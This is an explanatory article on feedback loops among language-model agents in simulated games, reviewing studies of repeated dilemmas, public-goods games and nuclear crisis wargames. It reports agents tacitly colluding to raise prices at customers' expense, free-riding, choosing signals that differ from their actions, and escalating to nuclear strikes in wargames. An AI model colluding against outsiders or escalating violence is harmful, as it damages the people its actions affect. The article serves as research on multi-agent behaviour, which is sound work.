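# Feedback loops among language-model agents in simulated strategic games

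## What is a feedback loop among language-model agents?

A feedback loop among language-model agents occurs when one agent's output becomes part of another agent's input and so affects what the first agent later reads. Each agent is a large language model (a program that generates text by continuing the text it receives) with a role, a goal, a memory of past rounds and a set of actions to choose from. Researchers place such agents in simulated games of bargaining, conflict, pricing or debate. Some use them as cheap experimental subjects for old questions in economics and international relations. Others want to know what will happen as people let agents deal with one another on their behalf. The two main risks here are that agents collude, cooperating at the expense of outsiders or of their assigned task, and that they converge on a shared view for reasons unrelated to its truth.

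In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran a simple game in which two agents each choose ATTACK or DO_NOTHING, and any attack ends the game. The best outcome for an agent is to attack while the other does nothing. Mutual peace is second best, mutual attack is third, and doing nothing while the other attacks is worst. In period 1, each agent reads these rules, its name, the period number and an empty history. It returns an action, a message and reasoning that the other agent never sees. In the version with a public channel, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini repeatedly sent the same message, "I will do DO_NOTHING this period. Will you do the same?"

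The program running the game collects both replies before either agent sees the other's. If neither agent attacked, it builds the prompts for the next period. Agent B's prompt for period 2 contains B's own action, message and reasoning from period 1, and a shared log of both public messages. In one game, B then reasoned privately that A had signalled cooperation, that B had cooperated too, and that repeating the message would "sustain reciprocity". B's reasoning therefore relied on A's message, and B's next message would go into A's prompt for period 3.

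Without the public channel, the feedback loop carries much less information. The prompt shows an agent only its own record, so the agent can learn about the other side only from the fact that a second period exists, which implies that nobody attacked in the first.

### The parts of a simulation

The role prompt describes the agent's identity and the rules. The goal is the instruction about what to maximise, and small changes in it can change the rest of the game. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) told agents built on Google's Gemini Pro to maximise profit in the current round only, and play reached the ordinary competitive outcome. Agents told to maximise total profit over many rounds changed their moves only slowly, and their behaviour depended on their random opening moves.

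The action set contains the moves an agent may make, which may be just two words or any positive number. A message channel carries text between agents. Game theorists call these messages cheap talk when they are free to send and not binding. The referee is usually ordinary code that collects the moves, applies the rules and writes the next prompts. Yao and colleagues ran each agent in a separate session so that information could pass between agents only through the referee.

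Design choices about memory are the easiest to overlook. A model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the referee has to include the game's history in every prompt. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses one line per round, listing both players' actions and the agent's own points. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) compared several formats in a game where agents repeatedly choose routes through a shared network. Telling agents how their choice compared with the best available one made play steadier and closer to equilibrium. Agents that saw what everyone had done could start reasoning elaborately about the others' future moves, and some of that reasoning was wrong.

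Some designs also put a loop inside the agent. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), the same model drafts a strategic plan, criticises it and writes an improved version.

### The loop in symbols

Let hᵢ(t) be the history that agent i's prompt contains at round t. Let πᵢ be the agent's policy, the rule that turns a history into a probability for each action. A round then has two steps:

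aᵢ(t) ~ πᵢ( · | hᵢ(t))

hᵢ(t+1) = hᵢ(t) + what the referee shows agent i of a₁(t), …, aₙ(t)

In each round, every agent draws an action from its distribution, and the joint actions are added to every agent's history. Messages count as part of the action if the game allows them. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) studies the case where every agent sees every action, so all agents share one history. The probability of a full sequence of play is then the product, over rounds and agents, of the probability of each action given the history before it. A different draw in round 1 can change the probability of every later action. Two runs with identical models and prompts can therefore diverge early, so a single run is weak evidence about what a set of agents tends to do.

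In most of these experiments, the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, stay fixed. An agent that starts retaliating in round 6 does so because its prompt now includes what happened in round 5. Researchers call this kind of change in-context learning. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) argues that if the model is fixed, a player's strategy lies in the prompt. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) is an exception because it also trains its agents on the games.

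An agent can adapt to feedback, in the formal sense, without improving. *Learning on the Job* (2026) paired a fixed model, Mistral Large, with an external memory of verdicts and corrections, and the model's success rate on single attempts rose to 2.6 times that of a baseline with a static document store. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), by contrast, having a failed attempt in the context made small models more likely to repeat the same call.

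### Equilibrium, dilemmas and collusion

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium need not be good for the players, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* labels the payoffs T, the temptation to defect alone; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. When T > R > P > S, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Chupilkin ranks war and peace in the same order.

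In one game that Yao and colleagues ran, two agents each choose a quantity, and every unit earns 15 minus the sum of the two quantities. If both choose 5, each earns 25. This is the Nash equilibrium, because neither can earn more by changing its quantity alone. If both choose 3.75, each earns about 28.1, the most they can earn equally. But if one agent chooses 5 while the other stays at 3.75, the first earns 31.25 and the second about 23.4.

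In a repeated game, the players meet for many rounds and can reward or punish earlier moves. How much this restrains them depends on the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. At 0.9, ten points next round are worth nine now. A player with a discount factor near 0 hardly cares about later punishment and will take the temptation payoff now. The minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation depends on the payoffs.

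Yao and colleagues recorded how two agents moved from the competitive outcome to the cooperative one. Both chose 5 in round 1. In round 2 the first agent dropped to 4, which lost it a point and gave the other agent five points. Over the next two rounds the first agent moved to 3.75 and the second to 4, and in round 5 both chose 3.75. They exchanged no messages. If this restraint hurts someone outside the pair, such as customers facing higher prices, it is tacit collusion, which agents sustain only by observing and responding to each other's moves. Explicit collusion uses messages, as when two sellers agree on a price. The instructions may partly explain the cooperation, though. In their cooperative prompt for a companion game, the researchers explained the gain from mutual restraint and told agents to punish a rival that exploited them.

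Researchers have built such loops into several kinds of simulation. In repeated dilemmas, agents play a game like the ones above many times. In crisis simulations, they act as states and choose from moves that range from diplomacy to war. Agents in negotiation and alliance games can bargain, make promises and break them. In multi-agent debate, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and arguments, and then answer again. In naming games, agents from a population are paired off and score when they pick the same word. In market simulations, agents are sellers who set prices or quantities each round.

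### Loops that damp and loops that amplify

Engineers call a system closed-loop when its parts influence one another in a cycle, and open-loop when something breaks the cycle. FBSwiki's *Introduction* to control engineering defines a closed loop as stable if bounded disturbances produce bounded errors.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how little separates the stable case from the unstable one. Two agents each set a level of hostility at 1 plus k times the level the other has just shown:

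x' = 1 + ky

y' = 1 + kx

The prime marks the next round, and both levels start at zero. With k = 0.5, the levels are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 in the first four rounds, and they settle at 2. With k = 1.2, they are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they grow without limit, passing 25 in the tenth round. If an accident raises one agent's level by 1 after the agents with k = 0.5 have settled at 2, the other responds with an extra 0.5, the first responds to that with an extra 0.25, and the effect fades. With k = 1.2, each response is a fifth larger than the increase that prompted it, so the effect grows.

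If the two agents have different values of k, the conflict escalates when the product of those values is greater than 1 and dies down when it is less than 1. For example, if one agent doubles every provocation, the conflict dies down when the other answers at 0.4 (2 × 0.4 = 0.8) and escalates when it answers at 0.6 (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Testing the first agent alone can't show which will happen. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about populations, that the behaviour of individual agents doesn't reliably predict collective behaviour.

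The two equations are a simplified relative of Lewis Fry Richardson's model of arms races, a pair of differential equations that describe action and reaction. Smith notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that Richardson didn't specify what the variables referred to, so nobody could test the model without adding an interpretation. Testing the simplified version likewise requires an interpretation of k. Language-model agents answer in words, from a limited menu of moves, and may not react in constant proportion.

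Experiments have found both stable and unstable loops. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), a model repeatedly transformed its own output. Successive texts grew more alike when the task was to paraphrase, but drifted without settling when it was to negate. The same model did both, so the difference came from the task. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) found that small open models played unstably in all four two-player games they tried. Letting the agents exchange non-binding messages made play more stable in all but five cases, which were mostly in social or team settings.

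Yao and colleagues disturbed a pair of agents that were both at 3.75. They forced one up to 5.625, the most profitable betrayal available, and the other retaliated with 5. When they then cut the first agent to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75. Because the researchers scripted both of the first agent's moves, the test shows how one agent responds but leaves open whether two free agents would have damped the disturbance and returned to 3.75 on their own.

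Late corrections can amplify an error. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analyses a linear model of a group in which verification pushes beliefs back toward the truth. When the correction responds to an error one round old, its strength must stay below 1. With a delay of two rounds, this limit can fall to about 0.62. Above the limit, beliefs overshoot the truth by growing amounts. Itkin proved this for the linear model, but experiments with language models in the same paper did not establish that factual discussions behave this way.

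### How to tell whether the loop did it

Agents that end a game in war or agreement may have been heading there before they read anything from each other. An outcome is due to the loop only if it differs from what the same agents do alone or in the first round. Some experiments record this baseline. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), for example, reports a "round 0", the answer each agent gives before any contact with its peers.

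Most of the wars in Chupilkin's games fail the test. Of 80 games without messages, 52 ended in war, and 51 of those wars began in period 1. Of 80 games with messages, 34 ended in war, and 33 of those wars began in period 1. The whole difference arose in period 1, before any agent had read a message. It's therefore more likely that the changed prompt, which gave agents a public channel, altered their opening moves than that agents talked each other out of fighting. There is also little sign that messages kept the peace afterwards, because 28 of the 29 games without messages that were still peaceful after period 1 stayed peaceful to the end.

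*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of agents lost important facts between their first answers and the end of a discussion. The experiment divided the facts about a contested issue among several agents and counted how many of the important ones remained in at least one agent's answer after three rounds. Before any discussion, the answers of GPT-4.1 agents on news issues together contained all the important facts. About 66% remained after one round in which every agent read every other agent's answer, and about 32% after three rounds. The loss began when the agents started reading one another's answers, but they were also rewriting their own answers each round, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two effects.

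Comparing agents that converse with agents that stay silent can mislead, because conversation also makes agents produce a lot of text. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, separated the effect of interaction from the effect of producing text. They made eight copies of one model, identical except for a private briefing, and had them discuss a budget in changing pairs for 30 rounds. Each copy answered an unrelated ten-item personality questionnaire before and after. In two scenarios, the answers shifted by 0.917 and 0.912 points more with conversation than with the same briefings without conversation. These figures are sums over five traits, so the average difference is less than a fifth of a point per trait.

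Then the researchers gave other copies the same briefings and the same amount of writing, but no partner. Their answers shifted by 0.688 and 0.713 points more than those of the silent copies in the two scenarios, about three quarters of the effect. The remainder was positive in both scenarios but not statistically distinguishable from zero, with eight social runs and five solo runs in each. Zheng and colleagues also count each group of eight as one observation, because agents that have shaped one another's histories are no longer independent. By the same rule, a single run of a simulation with a thousand interacting agents counts as one observation.

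## When do agents cooperate in repeated games, and when do they defect?

In a repeated game, a selfish player has reason to cooperate only if future payoffs count for enough. For the prisoner's dilemma, a short calculation gives the exact threshold, which is a useful benchmark for language-model agents. An agent that responds to incentives should cooperate less when future payoffs count for less than this threshold, and one that responds to its partner should change its play when the partner does.

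### The cooperation threshold

Suppose both players use a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. Write δ for the discount factor. A player who keeps cooperating gets R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

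Cooperation holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

A bigger temptation raises the threshold, and a harsher punishment lowers it. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A player can always secure at least P by defecting, so no punishment is harsher than grim trigger's. So below 0.5, no pair of strategies can sustain mutual cooperation in every round in equilibrium.

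Sustaining cooperation requires more patience when the punishment for defecting is milder. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move, so a player can defect once and restore cooperation by cooperating in the next round. The player earns T followed by S instead of R in both rounds. With S = 0, this is unprofitable only if δ is at least 2/3.

Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because mutual defection is an equilibrium at every discount factor. An agent that defects even when future payoffs matter a lot may do so because it expects its partner to defect.

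### Prisoner's dilemma tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used these payoffs, with S = 0. Their prompts stated a 10%, 25% or 75% chance that the match would end after each round. If that chance is p, the probability of another round is 1 − p, which acts as the discount factor. The table compares the theory with what the newer pair of models did. The two middle columns give the expected total payoff from always cooperating with a grim-trigger player and from defecting against one.

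| Chance of ending | Discount factor | Always cooperate | Defect | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4 | 5.33 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Google's Gemini cooperated less when the game was more likely to end, as the threshold implies, but OpenAI's model did not. The two companies' older models differed in the same way. Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated in 63% of its moves at a 10% chance of ending and 47% at 25%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at about 80%.

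Six of the seven tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten programmed strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and two copies of each language-model agent. Every player played every other player. Each tournament had five phases, and the types that scored well in one phase got more copies in the next. In the tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16, and GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase.

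Matches in that tournament lasted 1.33 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves were opening moves and there was hardly any time for feedback. The gap between 2.2% and 95.7% therefore mostly reflects how each model opened after reading the odds.

The longer matches provide more evidence about feedback because Payne and Alloui-Cros measured how often each agent cooperated after each possible result of the previous round. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash returned to cooperation only 3.4% of the time after an opponent had exploited it, and GPT-4o mini did so 15.5% of the time. An agent that almost always answers defection with defection carries the effect of one defection into later rounds almost undiminished, whereas a forgiving agent weakens it.

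In the seventh tournament, those two models met Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a programmed player that estimates its opponent's strategy, and a player that moved at random. The chance of ending was again 10%. After being exploited, Claude returned to cooperation 62.6% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47.3% and Gemini 9.1%. All three cooperated in more than 92% of their moves overall. GPT-4o mini was about three times as forgiving as in the earlier tournament with the same odds, so its forgiveness rate was not fixed. But with one run per tournament, it's hard to separate the effect of the different opponents from chance.

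The agents also wrote a rationale for each of their nearly 32,000 decisions. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning drove the moves. In one case that fits this claim, from the 75% tournament, Gemini wrongly calculated that the match would last four rounds, and it cooperated. But the researchers never altered a rationale to see whether the move would change, so the evidence is a correlation between two parts of the same output.

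*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) tested responsiveness more directly by swapping one programmed opponent for another mid-match. When a defecting opponent replaced a cooperative one, the models' cooperation rate dropped by about 20%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the models adapted faster or slower than its ten human participants.

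### A dilemma that ends at the first attack

In Chupilkin's game, an attack ends play, so nobody can retaliate in a later period. He ran 320 games, 80 in each of four versions. In the baseline, two agents played for an unknown number of periods. The other versions added a third agent, announced that there would be exactly ten periods, or opened a public message channel. The program stopped every peaceful game after ten periods, whatever the agents had been told. Each model played 20 games of each version, and the table shows how many ended in war.

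| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known last period | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Making the last period known had the largest effect, which game theory explains by backward induction. Nobody can punish an attack in period 10, so both players should attack then. If war in period 10 is certain, restraint in period 9 brings no later benefit, so both should attack in period 9 too, and so on back to period 1. This argument appeared in 27.3% of private reasoning entries when the last period was known, compared with 1.2% in the baseline. Even Sonnet, whose baseline games were all peaceful, went to war in every game with a known last period.

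No threshold can be calculated for the baseline because the prompt ranks the outcomes without giving them numbers and leaves out what a player receives after a war. Agents can therefore justify either attacking or waiting. An agent that fears the worst outcome will attack, which GPT-5 reasoned "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". An agent will wait if it counts on many peaceful periods. Sonnet did nothing in order "to signal cooperation" and see whether a pattern would form.

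Like the baseline wars, most of the others began in period 1, before the agents had any feedback, so a feedback loop could not have started them. This was true of 59 of the 65 wars among three agents and 60 of the 80 in games with a known end. The versions differed mainly in the opening move, which came from the model and the prompt.

The best candidates for a feedback loop are the 20 games with a known end that were still peaceful after period 1. All of them later ended in war, whereas baseline games that were peaceful after period 1 almost always stayed peaceful. But in both versions Chupilkin showed the agents only their own records, and the countdown to a known end explains the late attacks without any feedback from the other agent.

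The results also suggest that models from the same company don't always share a strategic style. OpenAI's models were more cooperative than Google's in every tournament that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran, but GPT-5 was the most warlike of the four models here. The models belong to different generations and the games differ, so neither result can be used to predict the other.

### Joint gains and fairness

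Agents in the experiments of Yao and colleagues also knew that they would play ten rounds, yet they cooperated almost to the end. Besides the quantity game described earlier, the researchers ran a game in which two agents bid for shares of a resource. The whole resource is worth 2 to either agent. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share in proportion to it. In the Nash equilibrium both bid 0.5, so each gets half the resource, worth 1, and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9.

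In one recorded game, the first agent cut its bid to 0.1 and the second cut its bid to 0.2. The first agent received only a third of the resource but earned about 0.57, more than before. It reasoned that the second agent hadn't yet seen the lower bid and would probably match it, so it stayed at 0.1. Over three successive trials, pairs of agents moved close to the outcome with the highest joint earnings.

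To explain such play, Yao and colleagues describe each agent as if it maximised

own payoff + θ × the others' payoffs − (γ/2) × the squared gaps between its action and theirs

If θ and γ are both zero, the agent is purely selfish. If θ is 1 and γ is 0, it maximises joint earnings. A positive γ pulls the agents toward equal actions, and the researchers connect it to the agents' talk of fairness in their reasoning. In the quantity game, the fitted θ rose from 0 in round 1 to 1 in round 5. Near the end of the game, it fell to 0.6 in round 9, and in round 10 the agents returned to the selfish best reply.

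The formula is more a description than a test, because a single action per round can't determine two weights, so some combination will fit almost any move. A comparison of what agents could see provides better evidence. Groups of more than two agents cooperated when they saw each agent's action but behaved erratically when they saw only the total, even though the total is all an agent needs to calculate its own profit. Yao and colleagues conclude that a notion of fairness is built into the agents. Retaliation could also explain the result, because an agent shown only a total can't tell which of its rivals defected.

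A known last round destroyed peace in Chupilkin's experiment but only shortened cooperation in Yao's. Yao's prompt encouraged both restraint and retaliation. Yao's agents also saw each other's moves, could change their own in small steps, and could continue after a betrayal. Chupilkin's agents had none of these advantages. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most.

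### Shared resources and reasoning models

With more than two players, the dilemma is about sharing. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a shared fund, which grows and is then split equally among all players. In a common-pool game, players take from a stock that regrows, and they ruin it if they take too much.

In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, agents had to manage a fishery, a pasture and a pollution problem. Only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to agents' inability to reason about the long-term consequences of what they took.

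Reasoning didn't help agents cooperate in one experiment. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared conventional models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Seven agents each received 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds and could contribute them to a shared pool. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the pool's members. With all seven in one pool, a contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to its owner, but if everyone contributed everything, each got back 32. Agents could also choose between a pool whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another and a pool without that option.

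The four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none of their agents were free riders (agents that gave five tokens or fewer). The reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. About 69% of o1-mini's agents and 51% of o1-preview's were free riders.

Results for OpenAI's o3-mini in the same data complicate the conclusion that reasoning caused this. The model has a setting for how much it reasons, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The average at the high setting combines generous and selfish agents, as almost 30% were free riders. Still, more reasoning went with higher average contributions within this model, while the comparison between models, which differ in much besides reasoning, showed the opposite.

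Later work is also mixed. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) contrasts these free riders with the reasoning models in a study by Zhu and colleagues, which followed the incentives more closely than chat models did. In that study, players' reputations affected how later partners treated them. *Same Method, Different Task* suggests that reasoning helps a model act on the stated payoffs, so it should increase either defection or cooperation, depending on which the payoffs reward.

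In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on four social dilemmas, each played once. All six defected throughout, whether or not they used reasoning, so the difference between reasoning and other models had disappeared in this simplest case.

### Habit or response?

Steady cooperation can look like a response to incentives when it is only a habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes tests to distinguish the two. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool. If the pool falls short of 120, a disaster wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p. If everyone contributes a fair share of 20, the group meets the target and each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, an average of 40(1 − p). The group therefore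 does better by meeting the target only if p is above one half.

Four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and paying couldn't help anyone. Claude Haiku 4.5 paid 20.9 units on average at zero risk. When the researchers used neutral wording and added that only the player's own cash mattered, it paid 0.3. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy paid better at each level of risk, but they hardly changed their play as the risk changed.

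In their basic prompt, Huynh and colleagues never state what the player wants, and agents without a stated goal seem to default to equal shares. The missing goal may also explain why these agents look much more generous than the ones Tewolde and colleagues tested, which defected in single-round games.

The models did respond to one another. When Huynh and colleagues placed a model beside five programmed partners, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in how much four of the models contributed. The level of risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. In groups of language models, GPT-5.6 Luna's contribution fell to 10.5 units when its five partners were copies of Grok 4.20, which overpaid. This looks like free riding on generous partners, but the opening moves weren't randomised, so the pattern doesn't establish exactly who influenced whom.

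Mixed groups also failed in ways that uniform groups did not. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always met the target by contributing exactly 2 each round. When Qwen3-235B took one of the six seats, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the others had not contributed extra to cover the shortfall. Qwen skipped this contribution about as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so its defection depended on the round number, much like the late attacks in Chupilkin's games.

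Realistic group behaviour is weak evidence that individual agents behave like people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) studied repeated dilemmas on networks and found that cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it does among people, even though the individual agents did not behave like individual people.

### Which strategies spread

If users copy whichever agents earn the most, the behaviour that spreads depends on what each strategy earns against the others. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They then had GPT-4o turn the strategies into code, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. The language models take no part in the matches, so the feedback is between fixed programs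 that react to each other's moves.

In populations of 12, high scorers gradually replaced other players until one attitude remained. When all attitudes started in equal numbers, aggression won 14% of runs with GPT-4o's strategies and 4% with Claude's, compared with the 33% expected if attitude made no difference. When two thirds of the population started as aggressive, aggression won 66% of runs with GPT-4o's strategies and 36% with Claude's.

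The payoffs explain why the starting mix of players matters. With GPT-4o's strategies, two cooperative players earned 3.00 points each per round, and two aggressive players earned 1.81 each. When the two types met, the aggressive player earned 2.09 and the cooperative player 1.55. In a population of only these two types, aggressive players earn more than cooperative ones only if more than about 78% of opponents are aggressive, so aggression sustains itself only above that share.

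Aggressive strategies did better when noise flipped 10% of moves at random, which made deliberate defections harder to distinguish from accidents. They also did better when the models criticised and rewrote their strategies before play, which raised the aggressive GPT-4o strategies' earnings against cooperative ones from 2.09 to 2.57. Willis and colleagues consider this dangerous because it makes aggression more viable. But the rewritten strategies did better by cooperating more, so they would also be less harmful than the originals if they won.

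*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to populations of 512 and to three group games: a public good, a collective risk and a common resource. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies with one of two attitudes, favouring either the group or the individual. Simulated users then copied the combinations of model and attitude that earned more. The next table shows total earnings after this copying, from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

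| Players per group | Public good | Collective risk | Common resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Selfish strategies dominated all three games in groups of 64. Cooperation is somewhat easier to sustain in small groups, because a few of them will consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and their members earn enough for others to copy them. The strategies were also based only on how many players had cooperated in the previous round, so players couldn't punish a particular free rider.

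Part of the effect of group size comes from the rules. The public goods game doubles every contribution and splits it equally among the group, so a contributor gets back half of its own contribution in a group of 4 but only about 3% in a group of 64. Agents in larger groups had a stronger incentive to free ride even before any agent had reacted to another.

Increasing the population can have the opposite effect from increasing the group size. Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six agents and varied the size of the population they drew them from. When the whole population was a single group, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed least and so always earned more than the other members. At a 90% risk of disaster, the models that selection favoured met the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30, groups containing Qwen missed the target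 often enough to lower its average earnings, and at moderate and high risk selection favoured the Gemini model that contributed exactly its share.

Changing the rules can also make selection favor cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues added four mechanisms to their dilemmas: repetition, access to a partner's record, a mediator that plays for those who delegate to it, and contracts under which players pay one another depending on their actions. In theory, each can support cooperation among selfish players. In practice, contracts and mediators were the most effective, while the cooperation that repetition produced deteriorated sharply when an agent's co-players varied. When the researchers let higher-earning agents become more common, cooperation under these mechanisms increased.

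## Why do simulated crises between language models escalate?

Crisis simulations give agents many possible actions, from diplomacy to nuclear war, instead of the two moves of a dilemma. In the best-known experiments, violence tends to increase. The agents may be responding to each other's hostility, in which case the feedback loop would be causing the escalation. But they may also have been inclined to escalate before they interacted, or the game may reward escalation.

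### The first wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight agents govern invented nations for 14 simulated days. All eight ran on the same model. Each day the agents reasoned privately and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. Another language model described the consequences, and its description went into the next day's prompts. The researchers scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

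Military capacity rose steadily with all five models the researchers tested, even when the scenario began without an attack. They call this an arms-race dynamic. Nuclear strikes were rare except with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that lacks the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear.

These games give only weak evidence of a loop. Every model's average score was already above zero on the first day, before the agents had read anything from one another. Scores were higher at the end than at the start in every condition, but most of those increases weren't statistically significant. And a general build-up of weapons is an arms race only if each nation arms because the others do. An agent that bought weapons every day regardless of its neighbours would produce the same rising curve.

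### How a nuclear crisis game works

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a two-player game that separates what an agent announces from what it does. One player led Alpha, which had the better nuclear arsenal, and the other led Beta, which had the larger army. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

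At the start of each turn, an agent writes an assessment of the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to forecast. It then predicts the opponent's next action. Finally, it announces an intention, called the signal, and chooses an action, which may differ from the signal. Both agents do this simultaneously, and neither sees the other's signal or action until the turn is over.

The actions form a ladder of 30 rungs, adapted from one that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Agents read only a verbal description of each rung, but the program assigns it a number. Complete surrender is −95 and a return to pre-crisis positions is 0. A full conventional assault is 80, and announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" is 125. The first battlefield nuclear strike is 450, threats to destroy cities are 850 and 950, and all-out nuclear war is 1000.

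The program gives territory to the side whose action escalated further, in proportion to the gap between the two actions' numbers. A lead of five points ends the game. Strategic threats, at 850 and 950, count only as much as a lesser nuclear threat unless one side has already crossed 450. This gives agents an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, so that their strategic threats can gain more territory.

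Each agent's next prompt contains the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns, with a mark showing whether they matched. If a nuclear action went far beyond its signal, a separate memory keeps that event for longer. The event loses about 15% of its weight each turn but can still influence an agent ten turns later. Payne based this separate memory on research into how people remember intense moments. Unexpected restraint has no equivalent memory, so the design makes agents remember provocation for longer than reassurance.

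The game also has accidents. When an agent chooses an action at 125 or above, the program has a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. The agent learns that this was an accident, but its opponent sees only the more violent act.

### What the 95 per cent measures

The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a percentage of its 14 appearances. Each model has 14 appearances because a game against a copy of itself counts twice.

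| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | Tactical level (450+) | Strategic threat (850+) | Strategic war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars were accidents. It chose 950 in one game and 725 in the other, and the accident rule raised each to 1000. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so by the fourth turn of a scenario in which, according to the prompt, whoever struck first would probably survive.

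The most widely repeated result is that 95% of the games saw tactical nuclear use. League and Dawson (2026) cite it that way in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, but King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, describes the 95% as games in which models threatened nuclear strikes. Payne calls it use, but he counts games in which at least one action reached 450 or higher on the escalation ladder, which includes threats at 850 and 950. He writes that strategic threats without earlier nuclear use occurred three times. If those were three separate games in which nobody later fired, a nuclear strike took place in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%. The counts also include actions that reached 450 only because of an accident. The confusion is understandable because 95% is also the share of games in which both sides reached nuclear signalling.

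The 95% figure is the share of games in which either side chose an action at 450 or above at least once. Excluding the last turn of each game, the agents made just over 600 choices, and 28 of them, less than 5%, were at that level. The share of games is much higher because a game lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave each side many chances to make such a choice. The one game that stayed below 450 was GPT-5.2 against itself, which ran for the full 40 turns without either side going above 125.

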